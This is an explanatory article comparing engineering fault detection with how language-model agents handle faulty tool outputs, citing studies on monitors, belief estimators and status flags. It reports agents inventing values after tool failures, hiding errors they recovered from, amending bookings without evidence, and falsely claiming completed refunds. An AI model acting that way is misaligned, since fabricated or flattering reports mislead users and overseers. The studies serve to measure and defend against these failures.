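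### Checking the answer in code

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second and stronger language model that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and can send advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also checks the final answer. An early version simply asked the monitor model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The researchers therefore moved most of the checking into ordinary code:

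- If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output, the code rejects the answer.
- If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the code asks the agent to restate it.
- If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. It does this before rejecting a value for being absent from the outputs, since a correct total often appears in none of them.
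- Only then does a language model check whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

When the monitor rejects an answer, it gives advice, and the agent may revise once. With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the final language-model check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%. Fabrication fell for every model, though Haiku's correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The two versions differed only in the last check, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the code rather than from a stronger model's advice along the way.

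The recalculation is a residual test like the flow balances, but it compares the agent's answer with the tool outputs, not with the world. If the agent had reported $35,000 in the revenue example, the code would have added up the rows, got $32,000 and rejected the answer. The agent's actual answer of $32,000 leaves a residual of zero and passes. For partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the last check didn't reduce it at all. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted, because only an error triggers it and a truncated table doesn't produce one.

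### Right answers after wrong evidence

A wrong tool output doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. They altered 3,175 runs across three models. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still reached the right answer, and 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages refer to all judged runs, about 63% of the runs that recovered didn't acknowledge the error.

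GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

The conditions favoured recovery because the agents had already answered these questions correctly, and the tool gave only one false output and returned correct results after that. Some models may also have known the answers from training. In the partial-data tests, the fault recurred at every call and no model could have memorized the figures, and agents recovered in only 39.5% of runs.

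When an agent recovers from a false result without reporting it, no one else learns of the fault. The user sees a correct answer and has no reason to repair the tool. The next agent may then get the same false result and have no second source to correct it. A vote among three aircraft sensors can hide a failure in the same way. The output stays correct after one sensor fails, but unless the system reports the disagreement, the crew won't know that a second failure could now make the vote fail.

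The final answer also doesn't show what the agent did along the way. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* examined simulated airline agents after a lookup they needed had failed. Some completed the task but changed records without evidence for the change. An agent might, for instance, fail to read a passenger's booking and amend it anyway. If its guess is right, a test based only on the outcome will record a success.

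### Locating the fault

Two balances were enough to show that flow meter C was reading too high. An agent's wrong statement is harder to trace, because several different faults can produce the same sentence. Suppose the purchasing agent writes that there are 47 umbrellas in stock when there are none:

| Where the fault lies | What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The cache returned an old count | The right request and a reply of 47 |
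| Arguments | The agent sent the code for raincoats | The wrong request and a correct reply of 47 |
| Reading | The reply said 47 on order and 0 on the shelf | The right request and a correct reply |
| Invention | The reply contained no usable number | No 47 in any reply |

Someone with a complete log can recognize the last three if they know which product code the agent should have sent. In the first case, the log looks the same as it would if the tool were working.

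In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather lookup. The tool then returned the weather for Manchester, as requested, but someone who read only the final answer might reasonably have blamed the weather service. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

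Sometimes the responsibility for a wrong result is shared. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with a slightly wrong filter name, and a service ignored the filter, which led to a wrong count. Correcting the argument, the tool or the documentation would have prevented the error.

An agent can misread a tool's output even when the tool has worked correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe a question whose correct option combined a number, 98,770, with an equivalent formula. The model initially preferred that option. It then ran a Python program, which confirmed that the number and the formula were equal. After seeing this result, the model switched to the option that gave only the number.

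Estimates of how common such errors are vary, partly because studies draw the categories differently. Zhao and colleagues had people examine 240 wrong answers, and the examiners attributed 15.0% to the model misinterpreting correct evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts only 14 misread outputs among 1,430 records with a failure in using tools or evidence. But it puts 715 in a category that includes linking evidence to the wrong entity, which many people would also call misreading.

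Made-up tool results are easy to miss. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on replies that had a status of "ok" but no usable value. For the worst kind of reply, the model made up a value, passed on the unusable text as the answer or gave a false excuse in 45.3% of cases. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without calling any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In a sample of 85 runs, three human annotators had accepted eight such answers as correct. But the main cause was the harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message and then ended the run without making the call. So the surrounding software can be partly at fault even when an agent reports a number that appears in no tool output.

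*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) includes a checklist for distinguishing invented values from misread tool outputs. Before calling a value invented, the investigator must confirm that it is absent from everything the agent had seen up to that step, including the user's messages. To identify a misreading, the investigator looks for a relevant tool output and a conclusion the agent drew from it.

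Language models that try to identify which step caused an agent's error tend to blame the step where the error becomes visible. In an example from *AgentHallu* (2026), a person gave the agent an unverified claim at step 8 and the agent repeated it in its answer at step 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that the claim was unsupported but blamed step 10.

*DeFA* (2026) uses a more careful method. It draws a graph of how the error spread, then asks a language model whether correcting a given step would have turned the failure into a success. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave a wrong count. The method correctly placed the fault at step 16. The method is similar to leaving out one flow meter at a time, except that the language model estimates what would have happened, while the engineer can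 calculate it.

The task is much easier when the right answer is known at every stage. For *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote their own tools and stored the correct tool, arguments and output for each test, so a program could trace a failure back to the first stage that went wrong. Across seven models, altered tool outputs caused more trouble than altered requests, tool descriptions or running conditions. A shop has no stored correct output to compare with its stock lookup, because it relies on the lookup to find out what is in stock.

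### Clues that a controller doesn't have

Text also lets an agent catch errors that a tank controller would miss, even when nobody has written a rule to detect them. When Yang and colleagues replaced a correct search result with an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, agents adopted it in only 12.6% of runs, compared with 68.0% for a plausible wrong name.

An agent can use a date in a tool's reply to notice that the data is old. Sethi and colleagues included replies that had outdated or expired data but a status of "ok". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 7.0% of these cases with a neutral prompt and in 18.6% with a prompt that told it to rely on the tool's value. In the rest, it reported the problem or gave the value with a warning. With the cached count of 47, an agent would have no date to check unless the tool attached the time of the count.

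An agent can also consider the source of a result. Yang and colleagues told six models to take account of labels on search results, but the models made little use of them. They adopted false results in 75.4% of runs without labels, 72.4% with a Wikipedia label, 71.1% with a label for X (the social network), and 70.3% with an explicit label of low reliability.

Asking another tool helps if the second answer is correct. Telling the six models to check conflicting results with more tool calls reduced how often they adopted wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Tao and Yin found that a second attempt at the task worked well when only the first output was false. When later outputs could also be false, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking.

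Some agents can repair the fault themselves, whereas a tank controller can't free its own jammed float. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a blocked file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. Outside an experiment, however, someone may have blocked the file on purpose.

### Would newer models do better?

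Most of these results come from models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaynar and colleagues used two Llama models from 2024, a small Claude model from 2025 and DeepSeek-V4, the newest of the four. GPT-4.1, the best performer named in the Wikipedia study, dates from April 2025. Soni tested 19 models, including some from 2026, but those were mostly small or mid-sized.

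Some newer models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues gave part of their search test to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted about half of the plausible false results. False results replaced 33% to 40% of the correct answers that these models could give without tools. That is lower than the 56.4% average for the original 14 models, but the newer models were tested on only a subset of the questions.

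Dip and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6, a generation behind GPT-6.2, on wrong counts that a catalogue returned without signalling an error. The models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often, although it was the most accurate of the three when nothing was wrong. Telling Sol to check each count itself with extra queries cut its wrong answers from 89.4% to 2.5%. It also cut Sol's correct answers on tasks without faults from 98.6% to 29.2%, apparently because Sol then refused to give most counts.

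## Keeping the estimate of the world separate from the choice of action

In the tests by Dip and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly either reported a count as fact or refused to give one. Engineers, by contrast, can partly accept a doubtful reading, because their estimator also records how uncertain its estimate of the tank's level is. The controller then acts on that estimate, not on the raw reading.

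### One step of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator for systems with linear equations and random errors. Suppose it estimates that a tank is 50% full, with a variance of 4, so its typical error is 2 percentage points. The level sensor now reads 60, and its errors have a variance of 12. The filter calculates a weight for the reading, called the gain:

$$K = \frac{4}{4 + 12} = 0.25$$

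It then moves a quarter of the way from the estimate to the reading:

$$50 + 0.25 \times (60 - 50) = 52.5$$

The variance falls to 0.75 × 4 = 3, because even a poor reading adds some information. The filter then predicts the level a minute later. If the tank fills by one point a minute and the flow varies a little, the filter adds 1 to the estimate and perhaps 1 to the variance, which brings the variance back to 4, so the next reading gets the same gain.

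The surprise, here 10 points, is the difference between the reading and the prediction. It is a residual, so it can also serve as a fault test. If everything is working, its variance is 4 + 12 = 16 and its standard deviation is 4. A surprise of 10 is 2.5 standard deviations, and a working sensor would produce one at least that large about 1.2% of the time, or 18 times a day with a reading every minute. A reading of 85 would be almost nine standard deviations from the prediction, and the filter should reject it instead of moving the estimate to 58.75.

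Testing each surprise separately would miss the jammed float, though. Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 when the estimate is also 60. A minute later the filter predicts 61, receives 60 and moves to 60.75. Each prediction raises the estimate and each reading lowers it, so it levels off at 63 while the water keeps rising. No surprise exceeds 4 points, or one standard deviation. But the surprises all have the same sign, when in a working filter they should scatter randomly around zero. Their sum passes three of its own standard deviations after 15 minutes, five minutes before the water reaches 80% and the valve should close.

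### The separation principle

Control theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a controller can be divided in two without performing worse. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025), a term paper written at MIT in 2002, explains this result, which is called the separation principle. An optimal controller can consist of an estimator, which processes all the readings and past commands, and a decision rule, which chooses an action from the estimate alone.

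The principle requires a single controller with access to all the data, known equations for how the world changes, and known probabilities for how the sensors err. The estimate must be a full probability distribution over the possible states. For a Kalman filter with normally distributed errors, the mean and variance are enough to specify that distribution. A best guess alone usually isn't enough, because the right action may depend on how uncertain the guess is. Kreidl gives the example of a doctor who must choose between treating a patient now and ordering a test first.

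For the estimator to work from its last estimate instead of the whole history, each sensor error must also not depend on earlier ones. A stuck sensor violates this requirement. The usual remedy is to include the sensor's condition in the state, as in the earlier pair (85%, stuck at 60%).

This separation is useful because the estimator doesn't depend on the decision rule or on how bad each outcome would be. If the owner wants the tank 70% full instead of 80%, the engineer changes the rule and leaves the filter alone. If a better sensor has a variance of 4, the engineer changes one number in the filter, and the gain rises to 0.5. The engineer can test the filter on recorded readings from a tank whose true level someone measured with a dipstick, and test the decision rule on invented estimates. After an overflow, the engineer can tell from the log which of the two went wrong. The decision rule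 is less independent of the estimator, since the best rule can depend on how good the sensors are.

### One model for everything

In a basic language-model agent, the same model estimates the state of the world and chooses the action. If the lookup returns 47 umbrellas and the shop's books imply 0, the context contains both numbers but no variance for either, so the gain (the weight given to the lookup) can't be calculated from it. An agent that silently accepts the 47 is in effect using a gain of 1, which ignores the books.

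The model does give each source some weight. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use for a tool's influence on a model's log-odds has the same form as the Kalman update, with the tool's authority $\lambda$ in place of the gain. But a filter calculates its gain from stated variances, while $\lambda$ is a by-product of training. $\lambda$ also seems to respond weakly to information about reliability, since the low-reliability labels that Yang and colleagues added to search results made little difference.

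Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) also point out in *Belief-State Engine* that two histories can support exactly the same conclusion and still lead a model to different actions because their wording or order differs. A Kalman filter reaches the same estimate regardless of the order in which two independent readings of an unchanging level arrive, but a language model isn't guaranteed to do so.

### Agent-BRACE

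*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two language models. At each step, the belief model receives the goal, its previous beliefs and the new observation, and writes a list of short statements about the world. Each statement carries one of seven labels, which run from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". The policy model then chooses an action based on the goal, this list and the latest observation, without the rest of the history. The researchers trained both models together by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

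The tests used text games about carrying objects between rooms, searching a maze and cooking from a recipe. With the smaller of two base models, the system completed 72.8% of games, compared with 58.3% for a single model trained to act without written beliefs. With the larger, the figures were 79.3% and 74.0%, although the single model did better at cooking. The labels seem to matter, because allowing only "confirmed" and "unknown" cut the system's success rate with the larger model to 65.3%.

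These games hide things from the player but don't describe rooms falsely, and the system's instructions rely on this. They tell the belief model to mark each new observation as "confirmed" and to replace any belief that conflicts with it. In the tank example, these instructions would move the estimate from 50 to 60 and set its variance to zero. A false observation would also reach the policy model directly, because that model receives the latest observation as well as the beliefs.

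Singh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities and measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, although the paper describes the result as better than chance. Part of the poor score comes from the conversion, which counts "unknown" as a probability of zero even though more than half of the statements with that label were true. Statements marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, which is good but expected when observations are reliable.

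The separation is also weaker than in the tank. The belief model's reward includes the success of the task, so its estimates can depend on what the policy does with them. When the researchers trained only the policy and left the belief model fixed, average success fell by more than 21 points. The fixed model's beliefs may have been worse, or the two models may need to adapt to each other. If they do, engineers couldn't safely replace one without retraining the other.

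### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder took the estimate of the world out of the language model altogether. A conventional program holds the probabilities of all possible states and updates them by Bayes' rule. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities and chooses an action.

Their main test was the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle with two states. A tiger is behind either the left door or the right one. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one report of "left", opening the right door has an expected value of

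$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

After two matching reports, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 97%, and the expected value to about +6.7, so listening again is worthwhile.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games with the engine. It chose the safe door in 32 of 40 games both with no record of beliefs and when it described its beliefs in its own words. In those two conditions, it always opened a door immediately. The mechanism is plausible, but the six-game difference could be chance, and a second run of the engine with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games.

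The second task was an attack on a simulated network of six computers. Each computer was either vulnerable or secure, so the network had 64 possible states. The average score was −2.8 with the engine, 7.9 with beliefs stated in words and −5.4 with neither, but the margins of error overlap too much to rank them. The paper's abstract reports better scores on both tasks, but the results don't support that claim for the second task.

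Both tasks did include wrong observations, but the engine had their exact error rates and assumed that the errors were independent. Suppose every report of the tiger's position were "left", whichever side the tiger was on. After five reports, the engine would assign a 99.98% probability to the tiger being on the left. The engine flags any observation that is impossible under its model, but a report of "left" is always possible.

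The remedy is again to make the fault one of the states. Suppose the listening device has a 1% chance of being stuck, equally likely on either side. After five reports of "left", the engine assigns "left" a probability of 98.9%. After twenty, it assigns only 89.7%, because a working device that errs 15% of the time would probably have reported "right" at least once by then. The calculation is easy, but someone has to supply the 1%.

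### Belief-based world models

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model unchanged and gives it an estimator to consult. In a household game, the agent can ask where the mug is and get a list of places with probabilities. If there are ten possible cabinets, each starts at 10%. When the agent finds one empty, the estimator sets its probability to zero and raises the others to 11.1%. If the agent sees the mug, the estimator sets that location to 100%.

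The tests covered household tasks, simple science experiments and grid navigation, with three language models in two kinds of agent. Performance improved in every case when the agent had both these beliefs and a tool that checked whether an action was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved little on the household and science tasks, most of which it could already do, but substantially on grid navigation.

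Some of the gain probably comes from extra information. The household program had the game's rules for where objects can start, which the unaided agent lacked. In one task, Sonnet failed to find an egg that the game had put in the rubbish bin, but found it when the program listed the bin as a possible place. But the probabilities also seem useful in themselves. In a version of the game where objects were more likely to be in some places than others, agents finished sooner when they saw the probabilities than when they saw only the list of places.

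The update rules assume that observations are correct, and the experiments tested the value of accurate beliefs, not resistance to false observations. If the game wrongly reported the mug's cabinet as empty, that cabinet's probability would drop to zero and it would disappear from the suggestions. If the rules allowed for a 5% chance of missing the mug, the probability would drop only to 0.55%. If the agent then searched the other nine cabinets and found nothing, all ten would return to 10%, and the agent would have reason to search them again.

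### Text as a measurement

Research on physical systems shows that a filter can use text as a sensor reading. Miyoshi, Inoue and Fujimoto (2025), in *Language-Aided State Estimation*, simulated an irrigation canal in which people's messages served as a water-level sensor. They collected the messages in a survey, and one for a nearly full river was "Almost flooding this is scary!" A small neural network turned each message into probabilities for five ranges of water level. For comparison, another network turned each message into a single number, with an error variance measured on familiar messages.

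Without any messages, the filter's mean squared error was 0.73. The probabilities reduced it to 0.49 and the single numbers to 0.52. The researchers then used an unfamiliar dialect for messages about very low water. The error rose to 0.53 with the probabilities and 0.75 with the single numbers, so the single numbers did no better than ignoring the messages. One such message became 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 5, although the perceived level was below 0.2.

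The Kalman example shows how a genuine reading can do harm. Suppose the sensor's true variance is 12 but the filter uses 1. The gain becomes 0.8, and the new estimate is 58, with a claimed variance of 0.8. Its real variance is

$$0.2^2 \times 4 + 0.8^2 \times 12 = 7.84$$

which is nearly twice the 4 that the filter would have had without the reading. In this example, any claimed variance below 4 makes the reading worse than useless.

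Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*, found this effect in a robot's search for an object. Someone tells the robot "I left my backpack on the table" in a room with two tables. Their system uses a language model to list the tables the speaker could mean and a separately trained network to predict where on each table the backpack might be. It combines these into a probability map, which the robot updates using its camera.

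Predictions of where the object lay on a known table were scored by comparing the actual errors with the predicted variances. The score equals 3 when the variances are right and rises with overconfidence. The trained network scored 1.83 in familiar buildings and 3.42 in new ones. A general language model that supplied its own uncertainty scored 72 and 172, so its errors were roughly five to eight times as large as its stated uncertainty implied.

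They then combined each source of predictions with the same camera data. The table gives the average logarithm of the probability at the object's true location, relative to a uniform guess. A score of 3.77 corresponds to about 43 times the uniform probability, and −6.22 to about 1/500 of it.

| Source combined with the camera | Camera saw the object (44 runs) | Camera never saw it (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
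| None | −0.60 | −5.20 |
| Trained network | 3.77 | 1.65 |
| Language model, whole prediction at once | −6.22 | −1.15 |
| Language model, one location at a time | −1.85 | −2.93 |
| Vision-language model with overhead images | −2.26 | −4.89 |

In the 44 runs where the camera saw the object, all three overconfident sources did worse than the camera alone on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. This supports the main claim of Naveen and colleagues, but the result depends on the measure. With the same three sources, the most likely location was about 2.3 to 2.5 metres from the object, compared with 5.5 metres for the camera alone. They also beat the camera alone on the logarithmic score in the ten runs where the camera never saw the object. An overconfident hint can still suggest a good place to start looking, but it is a poor input to a filter because later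 evidence may not be able to correct it.

### Where the states and error rates would come from

Every estimator here works from a description of what could be true. The tank's level is between 0% and 100%, the tiger is behind one of two doors, and the shop's umbrella count is a whole number. But if the owner asks the agent why sales fell last month, nobody can list all the possible answers. An engineer could add "something else" to the list, but applying Bayes' rule would then require the probability of each tool output given "something else", which nobody knows.

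Singh and colleagues came closest to testing an agent without a prepared list when they removed both the game-specific list of things to track and the belief model's initial training on examples. Success with the larger model fell from 79.3% to 69.3%, below the 74.0% of the single model without beliefs. Kumar and colleagues built their lists by hand and did not settle how an agent could learn them in realistic settings. Long lists are also a problem because the number of possible states grows quickly. A network of 20 computers, each secure or vulnerable, has about a million.

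Error rates are easier to estimate where someone can check the truth. The shop could compare 300 stock lookups with physical counts. If three were wrong, its best estimate would be 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. The estimate would become outdated whenever the lookup's supplier changed its software. When Naveen and colleagues used measured errors to rescale the language model's variances, its score improved from 72 to about 4 in familiar buildings but was still between 8 and 10 in new ones. An agent that uses a website only once has no record from which to estimate the site's error rate.

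Even with low error rates, the belief model and the policy model may make the same mistakes, because both started as copies of one base model in Agent-BRACE and such copies tend to share errors. Suppose a reply gives 47 umbrellas on order and 0 on the shelf, and the belief model writes that 47 are confirmed in stock. The policy model also receives the reply and could detect the mistake, but it may well misread the reply in the same way. Singh and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. One way to find out would be to use different base models for the two parts and give both some misleading replies.

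The Belief-State Engine avoids shared misreadings in its own calculation, because Bayes' rule is arithmetic. But its observations arrive as fixed symbols such as "hear left", which need no interpretation. Most tool outputs would need a language model to turn them into such symbols first, and if that model reads "47 on order" as "47 in stock", the filter will update its estimate using the wrong stock count.

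## Error flags, independent monitors and safe fallbacks

An estimator needs a list of possible states and the error rates of its sources, and most agents have neither. Engineers also use simpler defences that don't need such a list or a law of physics. They attach a status flag to each reading, cause faults on purpose during testing, check that a command took effect, restrict what an unproven controller can do, and decide in advance what should happen when a check fails.

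### Status flags

Industrial equipment often sends a quality code with each reading. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between machines, has three levels of code: good, uncertain and bad. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* uses "uncertain" for a value produced under worse than normal conditions and "bad" for a failure. The OPC Foundation defines a bad result as one that the receiver can't use at all. Each level has more specific codes. OPC Labs' *UncertainLastUsableValue Field* defines one as "Whatever was updating this value has stopped doing so," which would be the right code for the cached count of 47. Aircraft instruments that use the ARINC 429 data-link standard also include bits in each message that show whether the data is valid, as UEI's *ARINC 429 tutorial* explains.

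Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's result can include a field called isError, which the tool sets to true if, for instance, a service it depends on has failed or the agent has asked for a flight on a past date. The model can then read the error message and try again. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a second kind of error. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, the model never sees this kind, although the specification allows the agent's software to pass it on. The protocol's designers have moved requests with invalid values from the second kind of error to the first. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* argues that a model can correct its own request if it can read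 the message.

| Situation | OPC UA code | Agent's tool result |
|---|---|---|
| The source is working | Good | isError is false or absent |
| The source has failed and reports it | Bad | isError is true |
| The value is old because updates have stopped | Uncertain (last usable value) | No standard flag |
| The value is wrong and the source hasn't detected it | Good | isError is false or absent |

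The two standards differ most in how they treat old values. The agent protocol lets a tool attach the time of the last modification to its output but does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires a freshness hint, the number of milliseconds for which the recipient may treat a result as fresh. The requirement covers lists and stored resources such as files, but not the results of tool calls. The period starts only when the recipient gets the result, so if a server passed on a six-hour-old count with a five-minute hint, the recipient could treat the count as fresh for five minutes.

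Neither standard helps if the source can't detect its own failure. A jammed float's electronics may still work, so its reading of 60% arrives with a good code. Wu describes similar cases in software. In one, a call to the language model that wrote a weekly review failed. A backup program filled the review with leftover headings and still recorded that the model had written it. In another, the operating system blocked backups to an external drive for 60 days. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results, and the system recorded these as normal. The tools now report denied access separately from empty results.

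Flags can also lose information as programs pass them along. One of Wu's daily digests failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The original error gave the real cause, a used-up quota at a model provider, but three programs relayed it in turn and each dropped some of the detail.

A missing flag is also ambiguous. Cognite's *Reference*, the documentation of an industrial data platform, treats a value without a code as good. Some of the Model Context Protocol's examples of successful results omit isError. A tool that has checked its data can therefore return the same signal as one that never checks.

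### What agents do with a flag

Kraishan tested how much agents depend on error messages, using 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Six models made 1,920 attempts, most of them with one planted fault. Three kinds of fault, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, produced an error message. The fourth silently changed the result, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another model read the call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

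Agents did so for 91.3% of announced faults and 58.8% of silent ones. Their scores on the three announced faults were within half a point of each other, although these faults call for quite different responses. This suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself.

Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% makes them look more observant than they were. Suppose that agents would have objected to 26.8% of results regardless of content. If $d$ is the share of silent faults they really noticed, then

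$$0.588 = d + 0.268\,(1 - d)$$

and $d$ is about 44%. The same correction gives 88% for announced faults. These are rough figures, because the judging model agreed with a human on only 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

Flags also affect whether agents report failures honestly. Sethi and colleagues used 1,024 requests for which every tool call returned something unusable, and based their main analysis on 688 of them. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the tool's value. When the result had the status "error", the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% for truncated results to the 45.3% mentioned earlier, for results in which the word "REDACTED" replaced the value. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for what the model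 should do when a tool fails.

The remedy was a short addition to the prompt that listed what counts as a failure and required the model to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 answers, 92 became honest and one became dishonest. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The addition also worked in the prompts of three existing frameworks, though less completely. In the worst of them, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

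The line also gives other software a flag to read. Over 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the answers that left out the line contained a fabrication, so a program should treat a missing line as a failure. But the benchmark contains no successful tool calls, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score, and the results don't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject good data. A cached 47 also doesn't fit any of the failures listed in the prompt, so a model would have good reason to mark it OK.

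Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into announced ones before they reach the model. For example, a small program around the tool could replace an empty or redacted value with an error. They haven't tested this, but it looks promising because models handled announced errors so well. For the purchasing agent, the same program could reject any stock count older than a certain age, if the inventory system supplies the time of the count.

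### Fault injection

Engineers test how a system responds to faults by causing them on purpose, a method called fault injection. UEI, for instance, describes testing aircraft electronics by sending out-of-range data or altering the bits that mark a value as valid. Testers can inject faults into an agent's tool outputs with a program that sits between the model and its tools and alters a chosen reply. They could set the simulated stock of umbrellas to 0, make the lookup return 47, and see whether the agent orders any.

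Unlike a simple tank controller, an agent may act differently when it gets the same inputs again, so the tester also needs runs without faults. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run of the same model on the same task.

| Fault | Runs that ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Silently changed result | 60.4% |
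| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Compared with the fault-free runs, only a missing tool clearly made a difference. Without those runs, a tester might conclude that silent faults had derailed 40% of attempts. The measure misses harm to the user when the environment still ends in the right state, as when an agent reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user.

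The variation between runs also means a handful of tests isn't enough. A tester would need about 380 independent runs with the fault and 380 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 63% to 53% at the 5% significance level.

In Kraishan's study, models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same three families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often.

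Differences in training may not fully explain why written reasoning helped in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, because the Claude pair in Kraishan's study is one model with extended thinking switched on or off. The gap in that pair was 6.2 points, although it wasn't statistically significant in a second analysis. Scoring may be another explanation, because Kraishan counted an agent as missing a fault if it noticed the fault but didn't write about it, while Kaynar and colleagues scored final answers. More reasoning doesn't reliably make an agent more cautious, so it is worth testing the exact model and settings that the agent will use.

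Kraishan also told two models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. A warning had helped a lot in the calculator tests by Sun and colleagues, but those models had only one result to consider, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task.

Fault injection can test only for faults that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them. Twelve involved something that no check had ever covered. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents, so recorded faults are useful for later tests. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend replaying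 recorded faults whenever the language model changes and logging the exact model version with every decision.

Safeguards need the same treatment. Wu found 67 automated checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught, and the check still passed. A safeguard that can't act looks the same as one that hasn't been needed yet, which was also true of the high-level switch at Buncefield.

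### Checking that an action took effect

The purchasing agent can use a separate call to check that its order was placed, just as a separate sensor shows whether an open valve is letting water in. Without this check, the agent may report an order that doesn't exist. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, meaning that the agent says it has completed a task but the records show that it hasn't.

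Advani studied 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program compared the final state of each simulation with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that the database didn't contain. That is 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs. Advani identified these claims by searching for typical phrases, a method that matched a human reader's judgement in 183 of 200 failures.

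False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently of the agent. The low rate is consistent with a second reading preventing false success, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the study had only one domain of this kind and telecom tasks differ from airline bookings in other ways.

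Having another language model read the transcript was a poor substitute. Advani scored these judges by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best of five models scored 0.64. Giving that model the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success.

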